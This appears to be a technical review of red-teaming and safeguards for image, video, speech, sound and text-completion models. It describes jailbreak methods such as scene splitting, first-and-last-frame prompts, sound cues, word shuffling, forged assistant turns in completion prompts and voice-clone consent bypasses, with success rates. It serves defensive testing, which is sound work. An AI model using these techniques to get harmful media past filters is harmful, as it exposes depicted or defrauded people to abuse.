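In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X caused widespread harm by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs posted on the site. They did not need to disguise these requests. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Later that week, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

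Grok is a chat assistant, but these requests needed only a photograph and a short instruction. An image-edit endpoint with the same filters would have been just as vulnerable, even if it kept no conversation history.

The case also shows why an output filter may need the original photograph. A picture of an adult in swimwear is often acceptable, and the finished image alone doesn't show that the person was fully dressed before the edit. A filter that compares the two pictures can detect the change, but not whether the person agreed to it.

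### What a tester has to add

For an endpoint that accepts pictures, a tester should start with plain requests on photographs of consenting adults or invented people. If those succeed, more elaborate attacks add little. Otherwise, the tester can try the same request in the text field, written on the picture with the text field left empty, and split between the two. Keeping the intended edit constant, as Ye and colleagues did, helps show whether a safeguard responds to the harm or only to how the caller expresses it.

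Chains of edits need a separate test. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends testing whole sequences because a forger can use later edits to repair visible flaws in a document or photograph. The tester's program should save every intermediate picture and count every request in the chain, including refused ones, towards the query budget. Repeating the last step in a fresh session will show whether the picture alone was enough to get the same result, without the earlier requests. Trying an equivalent picture from another source is also worthwhile, because a provider that tracks only its own model's outputs would miss it.

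The results should report refusals separately from harmful edits and include harmless edits in the same formats. Without the harmless edits, a filter that rejects nearly every picture with an arrow on it would look like an excellent defence.

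## Video generation: harm spread over time and sound

Like an image request, a video request usually contains one prompt, but the prompt can describe a sequence of events, and the clip has motion and often sound. The sequence can make a clip harmful even if each moment looks harmless. For example, a billboard might show the first half of a swear word and then the second, so no single frame contains the whole word.

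Most current video generators are diffusion models that generate all the frames together from the same prompt, so the middle of the clip has to fit both the beginning and the end. If a prompt describes a full glass at the edge of a table and then a puddle and shards on the floor, the model will probably show the glass falling, even though the prompt never mentions a fall.

This resembles Crescendo's gradual escalation in that each step looks harmless and the attacker can leave the prohibited part unstated. But a video model doesn't reply between scenes, so it builds up no record of its own answers that could push it further. The attacker also can't adjust the third scene after seeing the second without changing the prompt and requesting a new clip. The provider has the whole progression in one prompt and one finished clip, so a filter can check all of it before the user receives anything.

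### T2VSafetyBench

Many tests of video models take their prompts from the benchmark *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of its 12 categories also apply to still images: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, misinformation and copyright. The twelfth, temporal risk, covers clips that are harmful only as a sequence. It includes actions that look harmless in any one frame, objects that turn into something else, and elements such as subtitles that become harmful in combination. Later studies often count these three types separately, for a total of 14 categories.

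The benchmark contains 4,400 prompts. Of these, 2,325 came from a collection of 1.67 million prompts by real users. The researchers selected prompts that a text classifier rated more than 80% likely to be unsafe, then reviewed them by hand. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, and the rest came from attacks designed for image models. Because the classifier looked for openly unsafe text, the users' prompts probably include few that hide a harmful sequence in innocent language.

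Miao and colleagues score a clip by giving GPT-4 one frame per second. In most categories, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with human judgments. But a five-second clip provides only about five frames, so GPT-4 can miss a brief event between two of them, and it receives no sound. The four attacks below were also tested on sampled frames, so none of the results measures harm in the soundtrack.

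No model in the original tests was safest in every category. Some weaker models seemed safe because they could not depict abstract harms such as discrimination or temporal risk. Miao and colleagues therefore expect the risks to grow as video models improve.

### SceneSplit

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced SceneSplit, which turns a harmful request into a single prompt with two to five scenes. A language model divides up the story and describes each scene in milder terms. If the attempt fails, the program makes one scene more explicit if the clip was harmless, or vaguer if the service blocked the request, then sends the whole prompt again. It also saves successful strategies to reuse on similar requests.

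The researchers tested 220 prompts from 11 of the 14 categories, leaving out public figures, copyright and the type of temporal risk that includes subtitles. SceneSplit had up to 15 attempts per prompt, as did RPG-RT, an attack designed for image models. The researchers trained RPG-RT only against Veo 2.

| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo T2V-01-Director | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
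| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

With one attempt, SceneSplit succeeded 42.7% of the time on Veo 2 and 56.4% on Hailuo. Most of the gain over the original prompts came from splitting the story, while milder wording alone had little effect. On Veo 2, later attempts contributed about four-fifths of SceneSplit's total advantage.

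As with PAIR and TAP, much of that advantage came from what the tester's program learned from earlier results, not from repetition alone. On Veo 2, five attempts with a completely new split each time raised success only to 46.4%, while revising one scene at a time raised it to 60.9%. Reusing successful strategies also helped, raising success from 69.1% to 78.2% with the same maximum number of attempts.

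Lee and colleagues also scored the prompts with OpenAI's moderation model. For pornography, the average score was 0.79 for the original prompts, 0.52 for the complete split prompts and 0.25 for the individual scenes. Splitting would therefore help an attacker get past a filter that checked the whole prompt, and would help more against one that checked each scene separately.

### Leaving out the middle

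Another approach describes only what happens before and after the harmful event. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, use a language model to reduce a request to its first and last frames and replace sensitive words with vaguer ones. They approximate the probability of a harmful clip as

P(harmful) ≈ Σ P(Z | x₁, x_T), summed over every harmful Z

where x₁ and x_T describe the first and last frames and Z is a possible sequence between them. The attack is most likely to work when the two ends make a harmful middle the most natural way to connect them.

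The researchers tested 700 prompts, 50 from each category, on four commercial models. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on Hailuo 02, 52% on PixVerse V5, 49% on Kling 2.1 Master and 45% on Seedance 1.0 Pro, compared with 28% to 35% for the original prompts. The published procedure has no step for revising a failed prompt.

Both parts of the method mattered. Average success across the four models fell from about 52% to 15% without the reduction to two frames, and to 21% without the vaguer wording. Adding a description of a middle frame lowered success to 31.5%. Russinovich and colleagues saw a similar result with Crescendo, which usually failed once they named the swear word they had previously left unstated. However, the tests of the altered versions used half as many prompts per category, while the figures for the full attack match those from the main test, so some of the differences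 may come from the choice of prompts.

Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, search for the best pair of descriptions instead of writing just one. Their attack, BSB, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising rewrites while still trying some that it has rarely visited. Generating video is expensive, so most of the search uses text alone. A language model guesses which event a pair implies, and the program scores the pair as

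R = F · (0.5 · s + 0.5 · h)

Here F is 1 if both descriptions pass a local text filter and 0 otherwise, s is the similarity between the implied event and the original request, and h is the estimated harm. After each round of text search, the program generates clips for up to three of the best pairs and continues from the most successful one. It runs for up to three rounds.

The researchers compared BSB with SceneSplit on the same 700 prompts, with GPT-5 as judge.

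| Model | Original prompt | SceneSplit | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Kling v1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |

On Veo 3.1, BSB needed an average of 2.46 clips per prompt. Without the clips to guide the search between rounds, it needed 5.28 and success fell to 60.4%, so the text scores alone did not reliably predict what the video model would produce. Replacing the pairs of descriptions with ordinary rewrites lowered success further, to 45.2%.

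Results also varied widely by category. For pornography on Veo 3.1, success rose from 34% with the original prompts to 90% with BSB. For public figures and copyright, BSB never exceeded 36% on any model. Peng and colleagues suggest that these are harder because the clip has to show a recognisable face or logo, so some attempts may have failed more because of the models' limited ability than because of effective safeguards.

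SceneSplit did better than BSB on harmful sequences of actions in two of the four models, including Sora 2 (68% against 54%). A model may be able to infer a single event from what comes before and after it, but a particular series of actions probably needs more description.

### Sound cues in the prompt

*SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) exploits a video model's learned associations between sounds and events. Its prompts combine a neutral scene, a sound and a visual style. In a harmless version, a quiet kitchen and the sound of breaking glass could lead the model to show something falling, and a suspenseful style could make the scene more dramatic. The program revises one part of the prompt at a time, testing up to three candidates in each of three rounds. A language model first rejects candidates that look too harmful, which saves generating clips from them.

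SPARK succeeded 60% of the time on Hailuo 02, 58% on Kling 2.1 Master, and 52% on both PixVerse V5 and Seedance 1.0 Pro. The original prompts again succeeded 28% to 35% of the time. On three open models without built-in filters, SPARK's advantage was only three to six percentage points. This suggests the attack mainly helps prompts get past filters and has much less effect on how harmful the clips are.

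In a smaller test with the same settings, SPARK's success rates were only 34% to 48% on the commercial models. This test used 15 prompts per category instead of 50, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the gap.

The prompts describe sounds, but the judge received only frames. The results show that a sound cue can change what a clip depicts, but they do not show whether it also produces harmful audio.

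### Which results are comparable

The four studies all draw on the same benchmark, but their headline success rates come from quite different tests.

| Attack | Prompts | Judge | Frames judged | Maximum clips per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSplit | 220 in 11 categories | GPT-4o | A sample | 15 |
| Two-frame attack | 700 in 14 categories | GPT-4o | Two per second | One |
| BSB | 700 in 14 categories | GPT-5 | One per second | About nine |
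| SPARK | 700 in 14 categories | GPT-4 | One per second | Nine |

SceneSplit's results show how much these choices can matter. Its success rate on Sora 2 was 68.6% in its own paper but 52.3% in Peng and colleagues' test, which included three more categories, all difficult for SceneSplit. On the 11 categories in both tests, its average in the second test was 61.1%, so the extra categories account for slightly more than half of the gap. The different judge and sample of prompts may explain the rest.

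The comparison between SPARK and the two-frame attack is less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that their attack beat VEIL, an earlier version of SPARK, on all four models. But they give VEIL success rates of 44% to 48%, well below the 52% to 60% that Ying and colleagues report for SPARK. The two-frame attack matches those higher figures on PixVerse and Hailuo but falls below them on Kling and Seedance.

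The two papers also report identical average success rates for the original prompts and for two image attacks, DACA and Ring-A-Bell, despite describing different judges and frame rates. The later paper may have reused the earlier results. If so, it scored its own attack on twice as many frames as the baselines, which would have given its attack an advantage because a clip counted as harmful if any one frame was unsafe.

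DACA and Ring-A-Bell mostly did worse on the commercial video models than the original prompts did. Neither attack used feedback from the video models to design its prompts, so these results don't rule out image attacks working on video. RPG-RT, which did use such feedback, came much closer to SceneSplit on Veo 2.

None of the four papers names a target first released in 2026. Kling v1 dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora 2. Newer models may have better filters, but they may also follow indirect prompts more accurately. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off between quality and safety in image-to-video models, which attackers can also influence through the uploaded picture.

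### Inferring a service's filters

Commercial services rarely explain all their safeguards, so researchers try to infer them from the responses. Ying and colleagues sent prompts to four services and examined the error messages and clips. They concluded that PixVerse and Seedance filter both prompts and finished videos, while Hailuo and Kling filter only the videos. The main text of their paper describes 50 trials, but the appendix mentions 100 prompts.

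An explicit error about the prompt is good evidence of a prompt filter, but the lack of such an error is only weak evidence that there is no filter, because the service may silently rewrite prompts or use the same message for input and output blocks. Even if none of 50 prompts triggered a filter, the true block rate for similar prompts could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty prompts across 14 categories is also only three or four per category, so the test could easily miss a filter for one kind of harm.

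In SPARK's tests on Hailuo, removing the neutral scene reduced success to zero in nine of the 14 categories. SPARK attributes this to the remaining text being flagged, but it had concluded that Hailuo has no prompt filter. The output filter may have blocked the clips, or the prompts may no longer have described the intended harm clearly enough.

A tester can get better evidence by recording the exact error and how long it took to arrive. A rejection within a second suggests that the service checked the prompt, while one that arrives after the usual generation time suggests that it checked the clip. Neither timing is conclusive, because the service may hold requests in a queue before checking them.

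### Sora 2's block rates

In tests of Sora 2, the benchmark's original violence prompts succeeded 30% of the time for Lee and colleagues and 34% for Peng and colleagues. If Sora 2's output checks had caught 95.10% of the unsafe clips from these prompts, as they did in OpenAI's own tests for violence and gore, at most 4.9% of single attempts could have delivered an unsafe clip.

Different definitions of harm probably explain much of this gap. Miao and colleagues count any depiction of physical aggression as violence, but a provider may allow a fight in a fictional scene. Lee and colleagues count a clip as harmful if it scores at least 60 out of 100. On the scale Ying and colleagues gave their judge, a score of 60 means the content only partly meets the definition and may be ambiguous. For pornography, where the definitions are probably closer, the original prompts succeeded on Sora 2 only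 0% and 4% of the time in the same two tests.

A high block rate also gives less protection against repeated attempts than against a single one. If a filter catches 95.10% of unsafe clips and an attacker generates 15, the chance that at least one gets through is about 53%, assuming the results are independent. At 99.70%, the rate OpenAI reported for self-harm, the chance is about 4%.

### Defences

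A stronger prompt filter stops many but not all of these attacks. When Ying and colleagues had GPT-4 check prompts for harmful intent, the original prompts succeeded at most 3% of the time on average, while SPARK still succeeded 14% to 30% of the time. They did not report how many harmless prompts the check would block.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, intervene inside the video model instead. Their method monitors cross-attention, the part of the network through which the words of the prompt influence the frames. It first records the normal range of attention for harmless prompts. During a new request, it reduces the influence of words whose attention is unusually high, by multiplying it by

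g = exp(−γ · max(0, z − τ))

where z measures how far the attention is above its normal average, τ is the threshold and γ sets the strength of the correction. Below the threshold, g is 1 and nothing changes. Two further adjustments keep the overall pattern of attention close to normal.

SafeCA reduced the success rate of unmodified benchmark prompts from 54.3% to 23.9%. It also reduced the success rate of T2V-OptJail, an attack that optimises prompts for video models, from 59.3% to 24.3%. With T2VShield, the best competing defence, the benchmark prompts succeeded 29.7% of the time. The paper's claimed reduction of about 20% is relative to this T2VShield result, and the reduction relative to no defence is much larger.

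SafeCA added 0.1 seconds per video, compared with 17.1 for T2VShield. But it changed harmless clips considerably. They scored 0.34 for similarity to the clips the model made without the defence, where 1 means identical. The changed clips were not necessarily worse, and their movement was slightly smoother by one measure.

The full SafeCA method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside developer can't add it to a closed service. For closed models, Liang and colleagues propose using it to find suspicious words and rewrite the prompt, and they show one successful example with Sora. They acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm implied over a long sequence, and they did not test it against SceneSplit, BSB, SPARK or the two-frame attack. These attacks use mostly ordinary words, which may not produce the unusual attention SafeCA detects. *TrajShield* (2026) proposes a defence that considers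 the clip's whole trajectory, which more directly addresses the weakness these attacks exploit.

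## Speech and sound generation: the words, the voice and the noise

The judges in the video studies received frames without sound, so they could not have noticed a harmful soundtrack. A test of generated audio has to cover the words, the identity of the voice, and any sound that isn't speech, such as a scream or gunfire. A transcript contains the words, but it doesn't identify the speaker, and for a clip of gunfire it is empty. Some harms also depend on a combination of these, such as a sexual remark that a provider allows in an adult's voice but that would be unacceptable in a child's.

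### Reading out and refusing

A conventional text-to-speech model determines how to pronounce a text, predicts the pitch and timing, and produces a recording. It learns to match the text as closely as possible and cannot answer with a different sentence, such as an apology, so any refusal has to come from a separate filter.

An audio language model processes both text and sound, and generates its output piece by piece, as a chat model does. A request to read something aloud is an instruction to the model, which may refuse because of its safety training. An attacker then has to overcome the refusal, as with a chat model.

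In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two conventional systems with three audio language models by asking them to read out harmful sentences: 413 English comments from YouTube and Reddit, 881 Chinese texts from social media, and 62 sentences of their own with one harmful word each. They gave each sentence ten attempts.

The researchers calculated the share of all attempts that a model refused and the share of sentences that it refused all ten times. They also used classifiers to score the toxicity of each recording's transcript, with higher scores meaning more toxic. These scores don't reflect tone of voice, which can make the same words more or less threatening. The table shows the results for the English and Chinese comments.

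| System | English: attempts refused | English: sentences always refused | English: toxicity | Chinese: attempts refused | Chinese: sentences always refused | Chinese: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS (conventional) | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |
| IndexTTS (conventional) | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 0.05 | 36.1% | 6.3% | 0.34 |
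| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 0.54 | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.37 |

The conventional systems read out everything, so an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak them. GPT-4o-mini-tts, which OpenAI sells through the single-request speech endpoint, refused almost half of the attempts on the English comments. This shows that a model can refuse without any conversation history.

Those refusals were inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused only 13.6% of the English comments on all ten tries, and the other 86% each got at least one reply that was not a refusal. GPT-4o-mini-audio was much more consistent in English than in Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that its safety training probably included more English material.

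A model that doesn't refuse a text may still not read it as written. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused none of the Chinese texts, yet its recordings scored 0.54 for toxicity, compared with 0.8 for the conventional systems. The model may have changed or misread some words, or the transcripts may contain errors. The researchers identified refusals by their opening words, so a refusal with an unusual opening would have counted as compliance.

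### Attacks on speech models that can refuse

Most chat jailbreaks are poorly suited to dedicated speech models, because the model may read any added role-play or argument aloud and spoil the recording. Chen and colleagues instead designed five attacks in two families.

The text attacks hide the meaning of a sentence from the model and restore it in the recording. Concat requests the sentence in separate pieces and joins the recordings, while Shuffle changes the order of the words. The audio attacks put most of the sentence in the text but supply the harmful word as audio. In the Read attack, a voice says the word; in Spell, it spells the word out; and in Phoneme, it pronounces the word's phonetic symbols.

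Concat works well with a stateless endpoint because each piece is an independent request and the attacker's software joins the pieces. The lack of history helps the attacker, since no single request contains the whole sentence. The audio attacks need a model that accepts sound as input, and GPT-4o-mini-tts does not.

The researchers tested the attacks on the three audio language models above, Google's Gemini-2.5-live, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano writes only text, so they connected it to a conventional speech model. For each system, they kept only the sentences that the plain request had failed to obtain in ten attempts. The plain request's sentence-level refusal rate of 100% in this comparison therefore results from the selection.

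On the researchers' own sentences, Concat and Shuffle reduced both refusal rates to zero for GPT-4o-mini-tts and Gemini-2.5-live. For GPT-4o-mini-tts, this result probably covers only about five sentences, because the model had consistently refused 8.1% of the 62 sentences. The English comments are a harder test for GPT-4o-mini-audio, which had consistently refused about 330 of them. It still refused 75.5% of attempts with Shuffle and 35.2% with Spell, but only 13.6% when the researchers combined the two.

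Some of the English comments were hateful without containing an explicitly harmful word. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused more than 60% of plain requests to read these comments, so it was responding to more than explicitly harmful words. But Concat and Shuffle got it to read every one at least once in ten attempts.

Chen and colleagues say that all five models initially refused most hate speech and that at least one attack then got each model to produce all of it. The first claim does not hold for Qwen-omni-turbo, which refused fewer than 10% of baseline attempts on the English comments. The attacks clearly reduced refusals, but the size of the reduction depends on how often a model refused without them.

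The text attacks generally succeeded more often than the audio attacks, but their recordings sounded less natural. The pitch of a spoken word depends on the words around it, so words recorded separately or in the wrong order don't fit together smoothly. This may matter much more for a fake speech that has to convince people than for a short insult.

### Checking the words before release

For a conventional text-to-speech system, the simplest safeguard is to moderate the text of the request, because the recording will contain the same words. An audio language model may receive part of the sentence as sound, so the provider has to check the output as well. Many of these models produce text along with the audio, so the provider doesn't have to transcribe it.

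Chen and colleagues tested this kind of check on GPT-4o-mini-audio with their 62 sentences. It caught 57% of the recordings from Spell and 80% or more of those from Read and Phoneme. It caught 72% of those from Shuffle, or 93% if the provider could restore the original word order. It also caught 85% of those from Concat, but only if the provider combined the text of a user's consecutive requests before checking it. They do not report how much harmless speech these checks would block.

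Platforms that host recordings have a harder task. AASIST2, a leading deepfake detector, recognised at most 25% of the recordings from GPT-4o-mini-audio as artificial. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to misclassify real and fake speech equally often, was above 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector tended to rate this model's speech as more genuine than recordings of people. Transcribing a recording and moderating the text caught at least 66%, but much less after the researchers added small distortions designed to be inaudible.

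### Cloned voices and consent

A cloned voice can do harm with ordinary words. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the nonprofit Consumer Reports, describes how the managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought he was speaking to his boss. Requests to transfer money are routine in business, so a filter that checked only the words would probably not have blocked this one.

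The main safeguard therefore has to come earlier, when a customer creates the voice. The provider needs to know whether the speaker agreed and whether the person giving consent is the speaker. OpenAI requires a recording of consent and a matching voice sample. The video company HeyGen requires verified consent and lets the speaker have the voice removed at any time, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026).

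Some providers apply different checks to different products. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, describes two kinds of voice clone. For a professional clone, the speaker has to read a text live, and software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, the customer only has to state that the speaker agreed. According to the report, nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones, and the company does not yet watermark its audio. An attacker would choose an instant clone if the quality were good enough.

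Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) concluded that four of six companies did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). This design is sensible because it imitates an attacker who has only existing recordings of the victim, while using the voice of a colleague.

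| Service | Check before cloning | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A tick-box or similar statement | The statement was enough |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Playing an existing recording from a computer was enough |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Harder to fake, but possible |

The reports differ on how well Descript's check worked. NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective and says the consent statement is hard to fake without a clone from another service, while IT Brew reports that the check was easy to bypass. Both could be right, since an attacker who can easily clone the voice elsewhere can use that clone to produce the statement. Unless such a check can also detect synthetic speech, bypassing it is only as hard as cloning the voice on the least protected service available.

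The services often could not be sure who their customers were either. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. This was in early 2025, and some of the services may have improved since. However, the Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) alleges that one person can still clone dozens of voices on Speechify without any intervention. The document is a complaint, and it includes no confirmation of this claim by a regulator or court.

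A tester can test these checks by trying to register a voice with recordings of a consenting colleague who isn't present, and counting how many attempts the service accepts. Sending harmful sentences to the speech endpoint would not test them, because the checks involve no conversation and a cleverer prompt would not help anyone pass them.

### Screams, gunfire and other sounds

Text-to-audio models generate sound effects and scenes from a description. Very different descriptions can produce almost the same sound, which is a problem for prompt filters. A scream during an assault and a scream after a workshop accident may be hard to tell apart, but the first description is more likely to trigger a filter.

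*AUTEUR* (2026) introduced an automated attack that uses this ambiguity. A language model plans the main sound, the surrounding scene, and the qualities of any voice, such as emotion and tone. A program then turns the plan into a prompt. If a filter blocks the prompt or the clip is too mild, the language model changes the scene or the voice but keeps the main sound. It can do this up to 20 times, and the target receives each version as a new request.

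Before the search, the researchers trained this language model on example plans and then by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 0.8 · H + 0.1 · s + 0.1 · v

H is how harmful two audio models rate the clip, s measures how well the events in the clip match the request, and v measures how well the voice matches the one requested. A prompt that the filter blocks scores zero.

The targets were two open models, AudioLDM and TangoFlux, and two commercial services, Kling and ElevenLabs Sound Effects v2. All four generated ten-second clips. The requests covered four categories: hate, shocking content, illegal activities, and violence and self-harm. The reported percentages imply 40 requests per category. An attempt counted as a success only if one audio model rated the clip harmful and in the right category, and a second audio model also rated it harmful.

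The researchers also tested the open models, which they had protected with a text filter, against two attacks adapted from image generation. FLIRT revises its example prompts based on the results. The adapted version of PGJ replaces sensitive phrases with descriptions of similar sounds.

| Target | FLIRT | PGJ | AUTEUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 60.6% | 43.1% | 71.9% |
| TangoFlux | 68.8% | 69.4% | 79.4% |
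| Kling | Not tested | Not tested | 95.6% |
| ElevenLabs | Not tested | Not tested | 73.8% |

The attacks designed for image generators also worked quite well on audio generators. FLIRT matched AUTEUR on shocking content on TangoFlux, at 87.5%, and its prompts passed the filter on AudioLDM as often as AUTEUR's did. AUTEUR therefore did better on AudioLDM mainly because of the sounds its prompts produced. *AUTEUR* does not report how many attempts the other two attacks had, so AUTEUR having more attempts may explain part of the difference.

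The description of the voice mattered more than that of the scene. Average success on the two open models fell from 75.6% to 35.3% without the voice description, and to 59.3% without the scene description. Success on the open models was lowest for illegal activities, at 63.8%, and highest for hate, at 85%. On the commercial services, it was lowest for hate, at 78.8%.

Kling's result mainly reflects how little it blocked. Its filter accepted 98.8% of the initial prompts, and the attack needed only 2.39 attempts per request on average. The paper gives no success rate for plain requests, so AUTEUR may have added little on this service. Prompts found on the open models also worked on Kling about 79% of the time.

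Human reviewers checked the clips from the open models and confirmed 86% of the successes counted automatically. If that share applies to AUTEUR, its average success rate on those models would be about 65%. The reviewers did not check clips from the commercial services. Even a confirmed clip may be acceptable in some settings, because film-makers, for example, need screams and gunshots, so a provider has to decide which sounds it prohibits before a tester can count failures.

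### One guardrail for words, voices and sounds

If no single check covers all three objects, a provider can run several and combine the results. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a guardrail with two parts. SoundGuard analyses the recording for a child's voice, a known public figure, or dangerous sounds. The other part transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the scores, for example:

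block if s_child ≥ τ₁ and c_sexual ≥ τ₂

where s_child is the score for a child's voice, c_sexual the score for sexual content, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds that the provider chooses. A provider can change these rules for a new product without retraining either part.

The researchers tested the system on their own benchmark, which includes speech, other sounds, and clips from red teaming with ElevenLabs. They compared it with general audio models prompted to act as guardrails. For speech, an answer counted as correct only if it judged both the voice and the content correctly. The table also shows how often each system correctly judged the words alone.

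| Guardrail | Speech: voice and words | Speech: words only | Non-speech sounds | ElevenLabs clips: voice and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 84.6% | 72.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 93.4% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 93.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% |

Gemini 3 judged the words almost as well as AudioGuard, and nearly all the points it lost were for the voice. SoundGuard had an advantage here because its training covered the benchmark's own categories and more than 6,000 public figures. The general models had to identify a celebrity from the voice alone, which some of them may be reluctant to do. On four other benchmarks, one of which Kang and Li helped create, AudioGuard led the best competitor by only 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

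Some of the figures are inconsistent. AudioGuard scores 89.0% on the ElevenLabs clips when both labels must be right, but only 79.0% on the sound label alone, which is impossible if the two tests used the same clips and rules. Gemini 3 scores 74.9% on non-speech sounds in one table and 57.3% in another, although both should measure the same thing. The published prompt for the general models asks for the speaker and a content category but has no field for sound events, so the non-speech comparison may be unfair to them.

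The main conclusion, that a guardrail can process the words correctly and still miss the voice, does not depend on those details. But the researchers deliberately kept harmful clips that ordinary transcript moderation had missed, so the benchmark cannot measure how often such moderation fails in normal use. They also did not test AudioGuard against an attacker who revises clips to get past it. In a test with background noise, its accuracy on speech fell only from 83.2% to 79.3%.

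### If a conversation replaces the speech endpoint

OpenAI suggests replacing its retiring speech models with a model for live conversation. Chen and colleagues did not test that model, but they did test GPT-4o-mini-audio, which customers can also use for dialogue. It refused 87.0% of attempts on the English comments, about twice the rate of the dedicated speech model that OpenAI built on it. The researchers suspect that the extra training for speech weakened the safeguards. A customer who moves to a conversational model may therefore get more protection from plain harmful requests.

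A live session also keeps earlier turns, which makes attacks like Crescendo possible, and a model that accepts speech can receive a harmful word as sound. Testers would have to add both kinds of attack and start a new session for each single-request test so that an earlier refusal or agreement can't affect the next result.

Testers would also need to check whether the model reads the text. Chen and colleagues had to tell the general-purpose models to read the text exactly and add nothing, because such a model may respond to a sentence instead of reading it aloud. Testers should compare each transcript with the requested text and record refusals, changed wording and faithful readings separately. They should also include harmless but unpleasant texts, since a model that refuses to read a villain's lines would be a poor choice for an audiobook publisher.

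## Text completion models

Of the four endpoint types, text completion gives the least protection against conversational attacks, because the caller can write a whole invented conversation into the single input string, including the first words of the model's next answer.

Anthropic's guide for customers moving from its old completion interface to its chat interface shows the two formats side by side. In one example, the user says hello, Anthropic's model Claude introduces itself, and the user asks it to explain glycolysis, the process cells use to break down sugar.

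| Part of the exchange | As chat messages | As one string |
|---|---|---|
| The user's greeting | An entry with the role "user" | Text after the label "Human" |
| Claude's introduction | An entry with the role "assistant" | Text after the label "Assistant" |
| The question about glycolysis | An entry with the role "user" | Text after another "Human" label |
| The place for the answer | The server marks it | A final "Assistant" label, which the caller writes |
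| Standing instructions, if any | A separate system field | Text before the first label |

In both formats, the model processes the greeting, the introduction and the question before it answers. In either format, the introduction may be text that Claude did not write.

A program can also append the model's real answer to the string, add a follow-up question and send the longer version. This makes Crescendo's gradual escalation possible on this endpoint, and the program can remove a refusal just by editing the text. Because OpenAI's completion endpoint has no message list, PyRIT does not class it as a chat target, but the model may still be able to process a dialogue.

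A raw completion endpoint, unlike a chat server, does not mark a pasted transcript as the user's text. If the endpoint also accepts the chat format's special markers in the caller's string, the caller can invent a reply that the model cannot distinguish from a real one.

### Base, instruction-tuned and chat models

How often a completion endpoint refuses depends largely on how its model was trained. A base model is trained only to continue text, but it sometimes refuses anyway, because a refusal is a plausible continuation of text in which an assistant receives a harmful request.

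*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The test counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, so it may have missed refusals that began differently. Some responses not counted as refusals may also have been nonsense, which LLaMA 1, the oldest of the three, sometimes produced.

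Readers of the post questioned whether these were untouched base models. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its training data, so the Qwen 1.5 model in the test might have been trained on model-written text too. The web pages used for training could also have contained ChatGPT's refusals. But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT's release, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short, and in many of them it said that it didn't understand or couldn't help. ChatGPT text in the training data therefore can't explain all base-model refusals, though it may explain why the newer models sounded so much like chat assistants.

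The text around a harmful request can strongly affect whether a model refuses it. According to a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt added only user and assistant labels. It refused all of them when the prompt included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant. Someone who controls the prompt can just as easily introduce a less scrupulous character.

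Instruction-tuned completion models, such as OpenAI's withdrawn gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, have also learned from examples of instructions and answers. They usually carry out a request, whereas a base model might continue it with more questions. This training does not by itself teach a model to refuse. Helpful-only models, for example, have had no training to avoid harm. Testers can therefore infer the expected input from the word "instruct" in a model's name, but little about the model's safety.

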